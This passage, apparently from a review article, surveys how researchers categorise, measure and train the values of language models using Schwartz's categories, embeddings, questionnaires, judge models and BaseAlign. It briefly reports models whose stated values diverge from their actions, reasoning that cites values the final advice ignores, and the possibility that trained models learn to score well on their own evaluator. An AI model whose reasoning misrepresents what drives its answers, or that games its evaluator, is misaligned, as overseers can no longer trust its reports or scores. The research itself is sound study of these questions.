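An item can also count twice within the same category. Suppose the universalism score is determined by "equality" and "social justice", which have two children each and share one of them, "equal treatment". "Equal treatment" then supplies half of the score, while each of the other two children supplies a quarter. A designer who wants the three children to count equally needs a different rule.

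Kim and colleagues also place some values under more than one parent. In their version of Schwartz's hierarchy, hedonism, face and humility each belong to both of the higher-order values they lie between. They tested whether these border categories behave like mixtures of other values by asking models to express two values at once. Asking for power and security produced an average face score of 7.6 on a scale from −10 to 10, the same as asking for face directly. This evidence for a mixture is limited because models asked to reject face still scored 5.1, so most of the high score may have had little to do with the request.

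### Finer categories

Narrower categories, such as Schwartz's 19 values, can separate meanings that a broad category combines. A text about a safe country and one about avoiding illness can then raise different scores. But narrower categories also have boundaries, as face and humility show, and self-respect can still express either success or independence.

The most extreme option is to report every item separately, so that a rise in self-respect doesn't have to be counted under any category. But the results become much harder to summarise. Ten categories form 45 pairs that might influence each other, while 56 items form 1,540. With so many pairs, some will appear related by chance. A score based on one item is also less stable than an average of several.

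*Values in the Wild* (2025) starts from a model's own language instead of a fixed list of values. It identifies 3,307 distinct values in the responses of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and organises them into a hierarchy with 266 groups at the first level and 26 at the next. The detailed list preserves distinctions that ten categories would lose, but anyone who wants a short summary still has to group the values and decide where the ambiguous ones belong.

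### Positions in a continuous space

Some researchers replace categories with positions in a space of many dimensions. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which serve as its coordinates. Training places texts close together if they are similar in some chosen way. A text about self-respect could then lie between achievement and self-direction without anyone having to assign it to one of them.

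Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, argue that schemes with 6 to 19 dimensions are too simple to describe the values in language models. To train their alternative, UniVaR, they wrote 4,296 questions based on 87 values, paraphrased them, translated them into 25 languages, and collected about a million answers from language models. They translated all the answers back into English so that UniVaR could not rely on the language itself. They then trained UniVaR to give similar representations to sets of answers that came from the same model and were originally in the same language.

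The main test was to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer. UniVaR was right about 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the best general-purpose embedding and less than 1% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to under 3% on questions unrelated to values, so it probably did not rely mainly on writing style.

This shows that UniVaR detects differences between models' answers to questions about values, but not which values differ. When two models are far apart in the space, a reader can't tell from their positions whether one gives more weight to security or less to pleasure. The test also assumes that the same model has distinct values in each language, so UniVaR scores better when it finds differences between languages, whether or not these reflect values.

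Kim and colleagues designed their embedding model, HIVES, to stay connected to named categories. They trained it on the texts that seven language models had relabelled by voting. The models voted on a path through Schwartz's hierarchy, such as self-transcendence, then benevolence, then caring, and on whether the text supports or opposes the value. People settled the unresolved cases and could assign several categories if more than one fit.

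In the first stage of training, HIVES learns to place texts with similar paths close together. For each level v of the hierarchy, training reduces a quantity called a contrastive loss:

Lᵥ = average of −log( e^sᵢⱼ / Σₐ e^sᵢₐ )

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between text i and a matching text j. Two texts match at level v if they have the same path down to that level and the same direction, meaning both support the value or both oppose it. The sum in the denominator covers all the other texts in the training batch, including the matches. The loss is low when a text is more similar to its matches than to the rest.

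Suppose a text has one match with a similarity of 2 and two non-matches with a similarity of 1. The fraction is 0.58 and the loss is 0.55. If training raises the match's similarity to 3, the loss falls to 0.24. The full loss averages over all levels. Two texts that support caring match at all three levels, while a caring text and one about protecting nature match only at the first, so training draws the two caring texts together more strongly.

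A second, shorter stage connects Schwartz's theory with moral foundations and with lists of rights and duties. To do this, Kim and colleagues grouped similar texts from all the theories and summarised them as 274 reference descriptions, such as telling a lie to protect someone's feelings. Training then moved each text closer to its assigned description and further from the others.

HIVES was over 20% better than UniVaR and its own general-purpose base model at placing texts in the order that the hierarchy predicts, and the correlation between its similarity scores and the hierarchy was over 50% higher. These tests use the same kind of labels as the training, so they show that HIVES learned the hierarchy, but not whether it places an ambiguous text where people would.

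The training method may separate texts that express the same value. Hedonism has two parents in the hierarchy, but a text normally gets only one path. If the models assign one hedonism text to openness to change and another to self-enhancement, the two paths differ from the first level onwards. The texts then never match under the published formula, so training treats them as no more alike than a hedonism text and a tradition text. The ranking test would also count an error if HIVES placed the two hedonism texts closer together than texts that share a higher-order value.

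Another of the tests fits poorly with Schwartz's circle. It gives a higher score when the directions for different values are closer to right angles, meaning the values are unrelated. But on the circle, benevolence is next to universalism and across from achievement, and a model with a perfect score would represent both pairs as equally unrelated. HIVES's directions for benevolence and universalism remain somewhat similar, which lowers its score.

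Kim and colleagues return to named categories to measure how strongly a text expresses a value. They accept the overlap between categories because a score for benevolence is easier to understand than a position in the space.

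## How are a model's values measured, and do human categories fit them?

The most direct way to measure a language model's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Researchers also score the model's ordinary answers, or compare its stated values with its actions. Most report results in Schwartz's categories, which describe how values vary among people and may not suit a language model.

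### Questionnaires written for people

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) gave the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The prompt presented all 57 portraits together and asked the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each person was like it, without explaining. The researchers averaged the three ratings for each of the 19 values, then subtracted the overall average from each result, as Schwartz recommends for people.

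With this basic prompt, GPT-4's profile looked very unlike a typical person's. Following rules came first among the 19 values, compared with 16th in a sample of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Caring for people one is close to came 18th, although it was first in the human sample. Many other combinations of model and prompt gave rankings close to the human one, with rank correlations above 0.8.

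It is unclear how much such a profile reveals about the model's behaviour. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Portrait* that language models' training data probably includes the well-known questionnaires, so a model may be repeating answers it has seen. The items are also abstract, and few users ask a chatbot anything like them.

### Scoring free text

A judge model can score what a model writes in answer to open questions. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, first had GPT-3.5 Turbo break a text into short statements that make sense on their own, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. ValueLlama, the specialised model that also helped select the texts for the Russian recognition study, then judged each statement. For every value, it estimated the probability that the statement was relevant, and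 the probabilities that it supported or opposed the value. If the statement was probably relevant and took a side, its score was:

w = P(support) − P(oppose)

A statement with a 0.85 probability of supporting universalism and a 0.05 probability of opposing it scores 0.80. If another statement in the same text scores −0.30, the text's universalism score is the average, 0.25. Irrelevant or neutral statements don't count towards the average.

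On 200 questionnaire items held back from training, ValueLlama classified relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time. The evidence from longer texts is weaker. Ye and colleagues scored 791 blogs and compared the results with those from an older method that counts value-related words. The correlations between the two methods were only 0.04 to 0.09 for the four higher-order values. Some of this disagreement comes from errors in word counting, which treats a blogger's mention of picking up some money as evidence that they value power.

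The main result comes from Ye and colleagues, who measured 17 language models with free text, a questionnaire and ValueBench, an earlier test built from questionnaire items. They calculated how the scores for Schwartz's ten categories correlated across the models. With the questionnaire and ValueBench, almost all the correlations were positive, although the theory predicts negative ones for opposing categories. Some models gave higher ratings to everything, but correcting for this did not make the results fit Schwartz's value circle. The free-text scores fitted the circle better, with positive correlations between neighbouring categories and negative ones between distant categories.

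Part of this fit may come from the judge, ValueLlama. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned how values relate to one another during training, and that this makes its scores more coherent. But a judge that has learned that power conflicts with benevolence could produce the expected pattern even if the models' answers did not contain it. The method also scores each statement separately for every value. One statement about helping refugees can raise the scores for both benevolence and universalism, which creates a correlation between neighbouring values, just as counting self-respect in two categories does.

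The free-text scores also predicted which of two models was safer, with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for ValueBench and 56.7% for the questionnaire. The comparison gives free text an advantage, because the scored answers came from prompts in the same benchmark that supplied the safety ratings, while the questionnaire was unconnected to that benchmark.

### Items tested on people first

Methods that use a judge or an annotator depend on someone's opinion of what a text expresses. Han and colleagues avoided this by finding out which texts appeal to people who hold a value. They took 104 real questions, some put to chatbots and others to an advice column or a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o write five different answers to each. An average of 46 people rated how similar each of the 520 answers was to their own thoughts. The raters also filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

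An answer became a security item if people's ratings of it had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much they valued security. An answer can belong to several categories if it correlates with several, so no annotator has to choose between them. To measure a model, Han and colleagues ask it how similar each answer is to its own thoughts and average the ratings for each category's items.

Some items probably passed the selection by chance. The 520 answers and ten categories gave 5,200 correlations, of which 549 were above 0.3 or below -0.3. With 46 raters, a correlation that large arises by chance about 4% of the time, so roughly 220 would have passed even if no answer were really related to any category. But models rated the items for each category fairly consistently, which suggests that many of them have something in common.

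Han and colleagues also tried their procedure on samples from two older datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA. Only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts correlated with people's values in the way their labels implied. Han and colleagues conclude that the other labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes. However, a text can clearly express a value without appealing more to people who hold it. If almost everyone approves of ringing one's grandmother every night, for example, approval would not correlate with benevolence, but the label "benevolence" would still be right. The low figures therefore show that the labels are a poor guide to who will agree with a text, but not that 90% or more of them are wrong.

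Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction generally scored highest, while power, achievement and tradition scored lowest. Larger models distinguished more sharply between the categories than smaller models from the same family did.

### Stated values and chosen actions

A model's actions may contradict the values it states. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models for this in 132 scenarios, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work in India. In each scenario, the model first rated how much it agreed with each of 56 values. In a separate task, it chose between two actions for each value, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. A language model wrote the 14,784 actions.

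Shen and colleagues found that models' stated values conflicted with their chosen actions in only 14% to 19% of cases, although average F1 scores were low, ranging from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The two figures differ because the F1 score measures only how well the two tasks match on items the model rejects, and models accept most items. Suppose a model rejects 10 out of 100 items when asked and chooses the opposing action for 10, but only three items are on both lists. The two tasks then agree on 86 items, yet the F1 score is 0.30. Shen and colleagues note the imbalance between accepted and rejected items and estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

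The counts of conflicts, out of 7,392 cases per model, also show their direction:

| Model | Accepted the value, chose the action against it | Rejected the value, chose the action for it | Conflicts (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 789 | 413 | 16.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0 |
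| Llama-3.3-70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 usually stated more values than it acted on, while GPT-3.5-turbo almost always acted on more than it stated. A questionnaire would therefore overstate how many values Claude Sonnet 4 acts on and understate how many GPT-3.5-turbo does. The gap between stating a value and acting on it also depends on the setting. For GPT-4o-mini, "choosing own goals" had the largest gap of all 56 items when the setting was the Philippines, but only a small one when it was the United States.

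Some of these conflicts may arise because one action can express several values. In one scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as acting on social power. The same behaviour could express ambition, an achievement item, or responsibility, a benevolence item, and a model that values either has not contradicted itself. People from the relevant countries approved 88% of a sample of 90 actions as correct, but that does not rule out the actions also expressing other values.

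Rakshit and colleagues tested models on written advice instead of multiple choice. For each scenario, a model first stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten categories. It then wrote the advice, and ValueJudge labelled the values in it. On 500 scenarios, the match between stated and expressed values scored 0.44 to 0.48 for the four models tested, compared with about 0.3 for random labels.

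Asking the models to reason in four written steps before replying lowered the match between their stated values and their replies by about 0.04 in GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It raised the match by 0.02 in Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, so the harm may not extend to later models. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure "pseudo-deliberation", meaning that the reasoning refers to values that the advice does not follow. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power or stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of the reply, while security and universalism were more likely to appear in both. Correcting only the reasoning barely changed the match, whereas correcting the finished reply raised it considerably.

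The scoring probably exaggerates this gap. ValueJudge counts a value only if removing it would change the recommendation, and the comparison treats an absent value as neutral. Suppose a model lists five values that its advice should encourage, then writes a short reply based on two of them. The other three count as mismatches even though the reply opposes none of them, and a person who gave the same advice would appear just as inconsistent.

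### Rating and ranking

Methods that use a judge model also need a scale. Because direct ratings vary so much between judges, Kim and colleagues used comparisons between texts to build the Value Intensity Database. It holds about 10,000 texts for each value, and each text has a strength between −10 and 10.

The strengths come from the Plackett–Luce model, whose two-text form Kim and colleagues used most. In its general form, it gives the probability of any ranking of k texts. If θ₁ is the strength of the text ranked first, θ₂ that of the text ranked second, and so on, then:

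P(ranking) = ∏ⱼ e^θⱼ / (e^θⱼ + e^θⱼ₊₁ + … + e^θₖ)

Each factor is the probability that a text comes first among those not yet ranked. The last factor is always 1, because only one text is left. With three texts of strengths 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%.

In practice, the rankings are known, and a program works backward to find the strengths that make them most likely. If one text beats another in 88 of 100 comparisons, and there is no other evidence, the program places their strengths about two units apart, because e² / (e² + 1) is about 0.88. It then converts all the strengths to the scale from −10 to 10.

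To score a model's new answer, the judge ranks it among five database texts whose strengths cover the whole range. It does this three times with different texts. The program then estimates the new answer's strength, keeping the strengths of the database texts fixed.

Ranking reduced disagreement between judges about a text's direction, and it also agreed better with human labels than rating did. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of texts with different ValueNet labels. Ranking put the texts in the order implied by the labels 84.2% of the time, and rating did so 77.4% of the time. Rewording the prompt changed ranking-based scores less, by an average of 2.3 points compared with 3.6 for ratings. The database scores were closer to people's own ratings than individual models' ratings were, differing by an average of 1.4 points compared with 2.1 to 4.2.

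Each value has its own ranking, so scores cannot be compared across categories. A developer can use them to check whether a new version of a model expresses the value of security more than the old one, but not to work out a value profile, which requires the relative weight of each category. A questionnaire can provide a profile because all its items share one rating scale.

### Do models' answers show the human pattern?

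A value profile in Schwartz's categories is most useful if the categories relate to one another in models as they do in people. Rozen and colleagues tested this by running five versions of their questionnaire prompt 300 times each, at two levels of randomness in the answers. For each version, they mapped the correlations between the 19 values, as Schwartz did for people. They then rotated and shifted the map to fit the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances that remained, so a perfect match would score 0.

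| Prompt | What the model learns about its role | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Name | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Persona | A short description that the model wrote earlier | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | One value that the person holds | 0.10–0.23 |

The value-anchor prompt told the model to answer as someone who, for example, cares about protecting nature. It gave the closest match in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and randomness setting, and tied for closest in another. The prompt mentioned only one value, but the model's scores for the others changed too. In five of the six models, scores fell smoothly with distance from the mentioned value on the value circle.

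The poor result for the basic prompt is less informative than it looks. The human correlations describe differences between people, whereas 300 runs of one prompt are more like one person filling in the questionnaire 300 times. Rozen and colleagues report that the answers to the basic prompt hardly varied, so there was little variation to correlate. Even a person whose values fitted Schwartz's theory perfectly might do poorly if tested this way.

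The success of the value anchor shows that models have learned which values tend to go together in people. They could have learned this from what people write about their lives, or from the many texts about Schwartz's theory. Either way, the result is evidence about the people a model can imitate, and does not show that a model with no assigned role has values organised in the same way.

### Categories derived from models' own output

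Some researchers argue that a list of values for language models should come from what the models write. Psychologists have searched dictionaries for values, assuming that a language has words for the values that matter to its speakers. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted this method by replacing the dictionary with a large collection of models' answers. One model extracted short statements from the answers, and another named the value behind each statement. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers measured the remaining values in 33 models, each under 21 different prompts, which gave 693 test subjects.

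They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups values whose scores rise and fall together. It produced five broad factors:

- **Social responsibility**, which includes equity, empathy and teamwork
- **Risk-taking**, which includes challenge, boldness and adventure
- **Rule-following**, which includes order, prudence and responsibility
- **Self-competence**, which includes confidence, achievement and recognition
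- **Rationality**, which includes objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence

The first four are close to Schwartz's higher-order values of self-transcendence, openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement. Risk-taking and rule-following also oppose each other, much as openness to change opposes conservation. Rationality has no obvious counterpart among Schwartz's four, but it closely resembles the "objectivity" category that Kiesel and colleagues added for arguments.

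Ye and colleagues used two measures to compare how well the new factors and Schwartz's categories fit the same kind of data. The comparative fit index measures how well a grouping explains the correlations, where 1 is a perfect fit. RMSEA estimates the remaining error, so lower is better.

| Measure | Schwartz's four higher-order values | Schwartz's ten categories | Five new factors |
|---|---|---|---|
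| Comparative fit index | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| RMSEA | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy in predicting the safer of two models | 81% | 74% | 87% |

The new factors do better on two of the three measures, but 0.68 is still far below the 0.90 that researchers usually require. The comparison also favours the new factors because it tested only the values kept for the new system, not Schwartz's own items, and an embedding model assigned each value to the Schwartz category closest in meaning.

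The new factors may also be less independent of human categories than they appear. The 21 prompts were value anchors, modelled on those of Rozen and colleagues, that told models to act as people with particular values. Much of the variation between the 693 subjects therefore came from these instructions, which may partly explain why the factors resemble Schwartz's higher-order values.

*Values in the Wild* avoids this problem by using real conversations. Anthropic's researchers took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on judgement as well as facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each of Claude's responses, and human reviewers found that the names fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time. This produced 3,307 distinct values, which fall into five top-level groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and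 reasoning), social, protective and personal.

Practical and epistemic values make up more than half of the values expressed. The most common values are helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). All of Schwartz's categories have some equivalent in the list, but few of the human schemes the researchers examined include values such as logical coherence. A profile in Schwartz's ten categories would therefore leave out much of what guides an assistant's answers.

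The two projects also define a value differently from Schwartz and from each other. *Values in the Wild* counts any consideration about what is good or right that seems to influence a response. This includes clarity, which may be only a feature of good writing rather than a goal that guides a life. The paper groups values whose names have similar meanings, whereas Schwartz and Ye et al. group values that vary together. A model can favour one value without favouring another whose name has a similar meaning.

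In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim tested whether such a detailed list can predict what a model will do. Tim used an existing set of 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 3,302 values from Anthropic's list against each other. An automatic grader had already scored how strongly each model's answer expressed each value. Tim ranked the values for each model with the two-item version of the Plackett–Luce formula, then used the ranking to predict which value would win on questions left out of the calculation. A single fixed ranking described some models' choices well and others' poorly. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

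A compromise would be to keep Schwartz's categories and add the values that people want in an AI tool, such as accuracy, clarity and thoroughness. This would preserve the link to human data and cover more of what assistants do, but the additions would overlap with the existing categories. "Helpful" is already a benevolence item, and Yao and colleagues associate completing a user's task with achievement. A thorough answer to a request for help could therefore count as thoroughness, benevolence and achievement, so the extended list would need a rule for such cases.

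### Comparing models with people

The main argument for keeping human categories is that they let researchers compare models with people. Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a man or as a woman and compared the results with the values of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. The male persona scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than the female one, but among the survey respondents, women scored 0.11 points higher. GPT-4o's left-wing personas also scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism than its right-wing ones, while the real difference was 0.03. Researchers could not detect these stereotypes using categories that have no human data for comparison.

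Using the same category names does not guarantee a fair comparison. The people in the survey answered Schwartz's questionnaire, while GPT-4o rated the items in Value Portrait, so half a point on one may not mean the same as half a point on the other. The finding about tradition is stronger than the one about hedonism because the direction of the difference is reversed, which a change of scale could not explain.

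*Values in the Wild* also lists 2,483 values that users expressed. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded a user's values only if the user stated them outright, but for Claude they also included values inferred from its choices. They found values in almost all of Claude's responses but in only 45% of users' messages. This difference comes partly from the stricter rule for users, so the two lists cannot show whether Claude and its users have different priorities.

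### Do the new taxonomies avoid multiple membership?

Values that fit several categories also appear in schemes derived from models. Ye and colleagues removed some values from their system so that each remaining one would belong clearly to a single factor. Schwartz also removed unstable items, and the drawback is the same, because models will still express the values that the system leaves out.

Some of the remaining values fit their factors loosely. A value's loading measures how strongly it is linked to its factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the value's variation that the factor accounts for. Achievement has a loading of 0.455 on self-competence, so the factor accounts for only about 21% of its variation. Responsibility is near a boundary in both schemes. It is in the rule-following factor here, whereas Schwartz counts "responsible" as a benevolence item close to conformity.

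*Values in the Wild* clusters each value into exactly one group, so its groups cannot show that transparency, for instance, may serve both honest dealing and sound reasoning. Some of Schwartz's categories also span several groups. Stimulation corresponds to "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor", among others. Even the most detailed level contains overlaps. Tim had a language model merge labels with very similar meanings, which reduced the list from 3,302 values to 2,940, but some of the remaining values would still be hard to tell apart in a single answer.

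The long list separates the autonomy of a patient, who needs to give informed consent, from that of a learner, who needs to become less dependent on a teacher. But a researcher who wants a single autonomy score still has to decide whether a response that supports a patient's autonomy counts towards autonomy, the patient's welfare or both.

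## How do value categories become training objectives?

Developers can also train a model with the score they use to measure its values. They need a target (such as a value profile with a high score for security), a way to score each output against it, and a rule for updating the model's weights based on the scores. Training methods differ in all three, so they also differ in how they treat an output that fits several categories.

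### BaseAlign

Yao and colleagues introduced BaseAlign together with the FULCRA dataset. It scores responses with an evaluator, a fairly small language model (DeBERTa-Large) that they trained on FULCRA's labels. The evaluator reads the definition of one category, the user's prompt and the response, and estimates the response's FULCRA label for that category: +1 (support), −1 (opposition) or 0 (no connection). Repeating this for all ten categories gives a value vector. The developer writes the target as a vector of the same kind, and the reward is the negative distance between the two:

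R(p, r) = −dist(v, t)

Here v is the value vector of response r to prompt p, and t is the target.

Yao and colleagues say they use Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two vectors differ. But some of their targets contain numbers such as 0.48, which the evaluator's scores would almost never match exactly. The Hamming distance would therefore be 10 for nearly every response. Their published distances for these targets are between 2 and 3.5, which fits a sum of absolute differences much better.

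One question in FULCRA is whether someone should pick a high-paying job with long hours or a lower-paying one with more free time. Suppose the target is +1 for achievement, +1 for security and 0 for hedonism. The scores in the table are illustrative, and the distance is the sum of their absolute differences from the target.

| Answer | Achievement | Security | Hedonism | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
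| Take the high-paying job, get ahead and build up savings | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the high-paying job, but negotiate free evenings and enjoy them | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Take the lower-paying job and enjoy the free time | −1 | 0 | +1 | 4 | −4 |

The second answer fully supports both target values but loses a point for also supporting pleasure. A target of 0 therefore rewards answers that have nothing to do with hedonism. A developer with no view on hedonism would have to leave it out of the sum.

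The update rule is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates a response, the evaluator scores it, and PPO adjusts the model's weights so that responses with better-than-expected rewards become more likely. A penalty for drifting from the original model limits the changes.

In the main experiment, Yao and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on 15,328 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The target was +1 for security, conformity, benevolence, universalism and achievement, and 0 for the other five categories. They compared BaseAlign with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to tell which of two responses is less harmful. The smaller baseline learned from the same responses as BaseAlign's evaluator, and the larger one from five times as many pairs. BaseAlign made the model less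 harmful than the smaller baseline did, with less loss of helpfulness, and roughly matched the larger one. GPT-4 and human judges also preferred its answers to those of the smaller baseline.

Yao and colleagues conclude that basic values make training more data-efficient. However, the evaluator had ten value labels for each response, while the baseline had one preference label for each pair of responses. Some of the advantage may come from more detailed labels, regardless of the categories used.

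They also tried five other targets. The table shows the average distance from each target before and after training.

| Target | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.00 | 0.51 | 49% |
| Benevolence | 0.83 | 0.79 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.30 | 2.24 | 32% |
| France | 3.38 | 2.52 | 26% |
| Netherlands | 3.17 | 2.41 | 24% |

The benevolence target had little effect, and a noisy reward may be part of the reason. The evaluator matched FULCRA's labels 71% of the time for benevolence, its least accurate category, compared with 87% on average. The same evaluator supplied the reward and measured the models' values afterwards, so, as with ValueJudge, some of the improvement may come from the models learning to score well on that evaluator.

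### Who chooses the target

Yao and colleagues suggest that a target could come from experts, from a national survey or from an individual user. They set the target for their main experiment themselves, choosing the four categories most closely tied to known safety risks and adding achievement to preserve basic ability. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training even positive values into a model can make it less safe.

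The national targets are average answers to the European Social Survey, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. France scored slightly higher on security (0.41) than on self-direction (0.38), while the Netherlands scored higher on self-direction (0.52) than on security (0.34). The trained models preserved both rankings.

A survey average and an evaluator score measure different things, though. A survey average of 0.41 summarises how much people say they resemble a description. An evaluator score of 0.41 would mean that one response falls somewhere between ignoring security and supporting it. BaseAlign also compares each response with the whole profile. Suppose the target for security is 0.5, and a model fully supports security in half its answers and ignores it in the rest. Its average matches the target exactly, but every answer is 0.5 away from the target and loses reward.

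Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, avoid this by choosing targets separately for each request. They used the questionnaire profiles of 152 people, selected for variety from a representative sample of 959 Americans. A judge model first rates how relevant each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values is to the request, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies that rating by the person's own score for the value, measured from the person's average:

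sᵥ = uᵥ × rᵥ

Here uᵥ is the person's score for value v, and rᵥ is that value's relevance to the question. The two values with the highest products uᵥrᵥ become the target, and irrelevant values are excluded. Suppose a question about changing jobs is fully relevant to security and stimulation (rᵥ = 1) and partly relevant to achievement (rᵥ = 0.5). A person who scores +0.4 on security, −0.6 on stimulation and +1.2 on achievement gets products of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.6, so the answer should express achievement and security.

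Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each of the 19 values. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. They combined the two adapters that a request called for, so this method needs no separate model for each person. A model trained towards a single value profile cannot switch to another for the next user, which is why Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, prefer to adjust values while the model runs.

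### Training on arguments

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) began the practice of training a model towards a full Schwartz profile in *From Values to Opinions*, and called it value injection. They wanted to predict a group's opinions from its values alone. They grouped 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey into 100 clusters with similar values, then added the average values of 28 countries. They trained a separate version of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, for each of these 128 profiles.

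Kang and colleagues used the Touché arguments, which can each have several value labels, as training texts for two tasks. In argument generation, the model learns to introduce an argument with "I would say" if the target group's profile scores every labelled value at least 3 on the six-point scale, and with "I would not say" otherwise. The researchers reason that whichever of an argument's values matters least to a person limits how likely that person is to make the argument.

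This rule makes the outcome depend heavily on how many labels an annotator chose. One of their profiles has scores of 4.2 for tradition and 2.9 for conformity. If an annotator labels an argument for going to church only with tradition, the model learns to produce it. If the annotator adds conformity, the lowest score falls to 2.9 and the model learns to reject it. An extra label can lower the minimum but never raise it, so arguments with many labels are more likely to be rejected.

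The question-answering task treats each label separately. The model takes an argument and outputs one of the argument's values, along with a rating of how much the argument is "like me", based on the profile's score for that value. For the churchgoing argument, it would learn to output a rating of about 4 for tradition and about 3 for conformity. The training data can therefore record that a group prefers one side of an argument to another.

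To test the models, Kang and colleagues first gave them the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They measured error as the squared difference between a model's scores and the target profile, with all scores rescaled from 0 to 1. Training on both question answering and argument generation gave an average error of 0.034, or a typical miss of about 0.9 points on the six-point scale. Training on question answering alone gave 0.053, and training on argument generation alone gave 0.182. The untrained LLaMA, with the profile and definitions in its prompt, had an error of 0.189, and ChatGPT with the same information had 0.146. The question-answering task closely resembles the questionnaire, which probably explains much of its advantage.

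The change carried over less well to ValueNet's everyday scenarios. The trained models had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.073 for the prompted LLaMA, and the improvement was statistically significant only for achievement and self-direction. Kang and colleagues had no record of what the groups did, although they describe this as predicting behaviour. They assumed that a group with a rescaled benevolence score of 0.6 should act benevolently in 60% of the scenarios.

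The opinion test is stronger evidence because it used people's real answers to other parts of the survey, including questions about politics, trust and well-being. The trained model had an average error of 0.099, compared with 0.137 for the prompted LLaMA and 0.169 for ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT tended to avoid answering such questions. A profile of ten numbers therefore helped predict opinions, although the comparison models are now very old.

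### From survey answers to behaviour

In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that Schwartz's values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this problem by training models only on survey ratings and then looking for changes outside the surveys.

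The researchers wrote 594 short descriptions of the ten value categories. One description of achievement, for example, was about setting oneself high standards and working hard to reach them. Combining the descriptions with differently worded questions gave about 16,000 examples. The researchers first recorded how each model rated every description from 1 to 6. To lower one value, they changed the ratings of its descriptions to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the rest, and fine-tuned an adapter on the result. They trained a control version the same way on the model's unchanged ratings, so any difference between the two should come from the new ratings.

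On descriptions that the models had not seen in training, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 points for Falcon3 7B, 2.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6 for Qwen3 8B. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

For the main behaviour test, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with one value, the verdict that someone who cared a lot about that value would give, and the verdict that someone who cared little about it would give. In one post, labelled "security", a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. Lowering the model's security value should make it more likely to blame the person who refused. Two people checked 290 posts and gave the value labels an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 for reasonableness.

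The measure, called probability gain, adds up the changes in the probability of each verdict:

PG = Σ wᵢ × (change in the probability of verdict i)

The weight w is +1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares a lot, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. Moving 10 percentage points of probability directly from one expected verdict to the other gives a gain of 20%, so the gains below are about twice the shift in verdicts.

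| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
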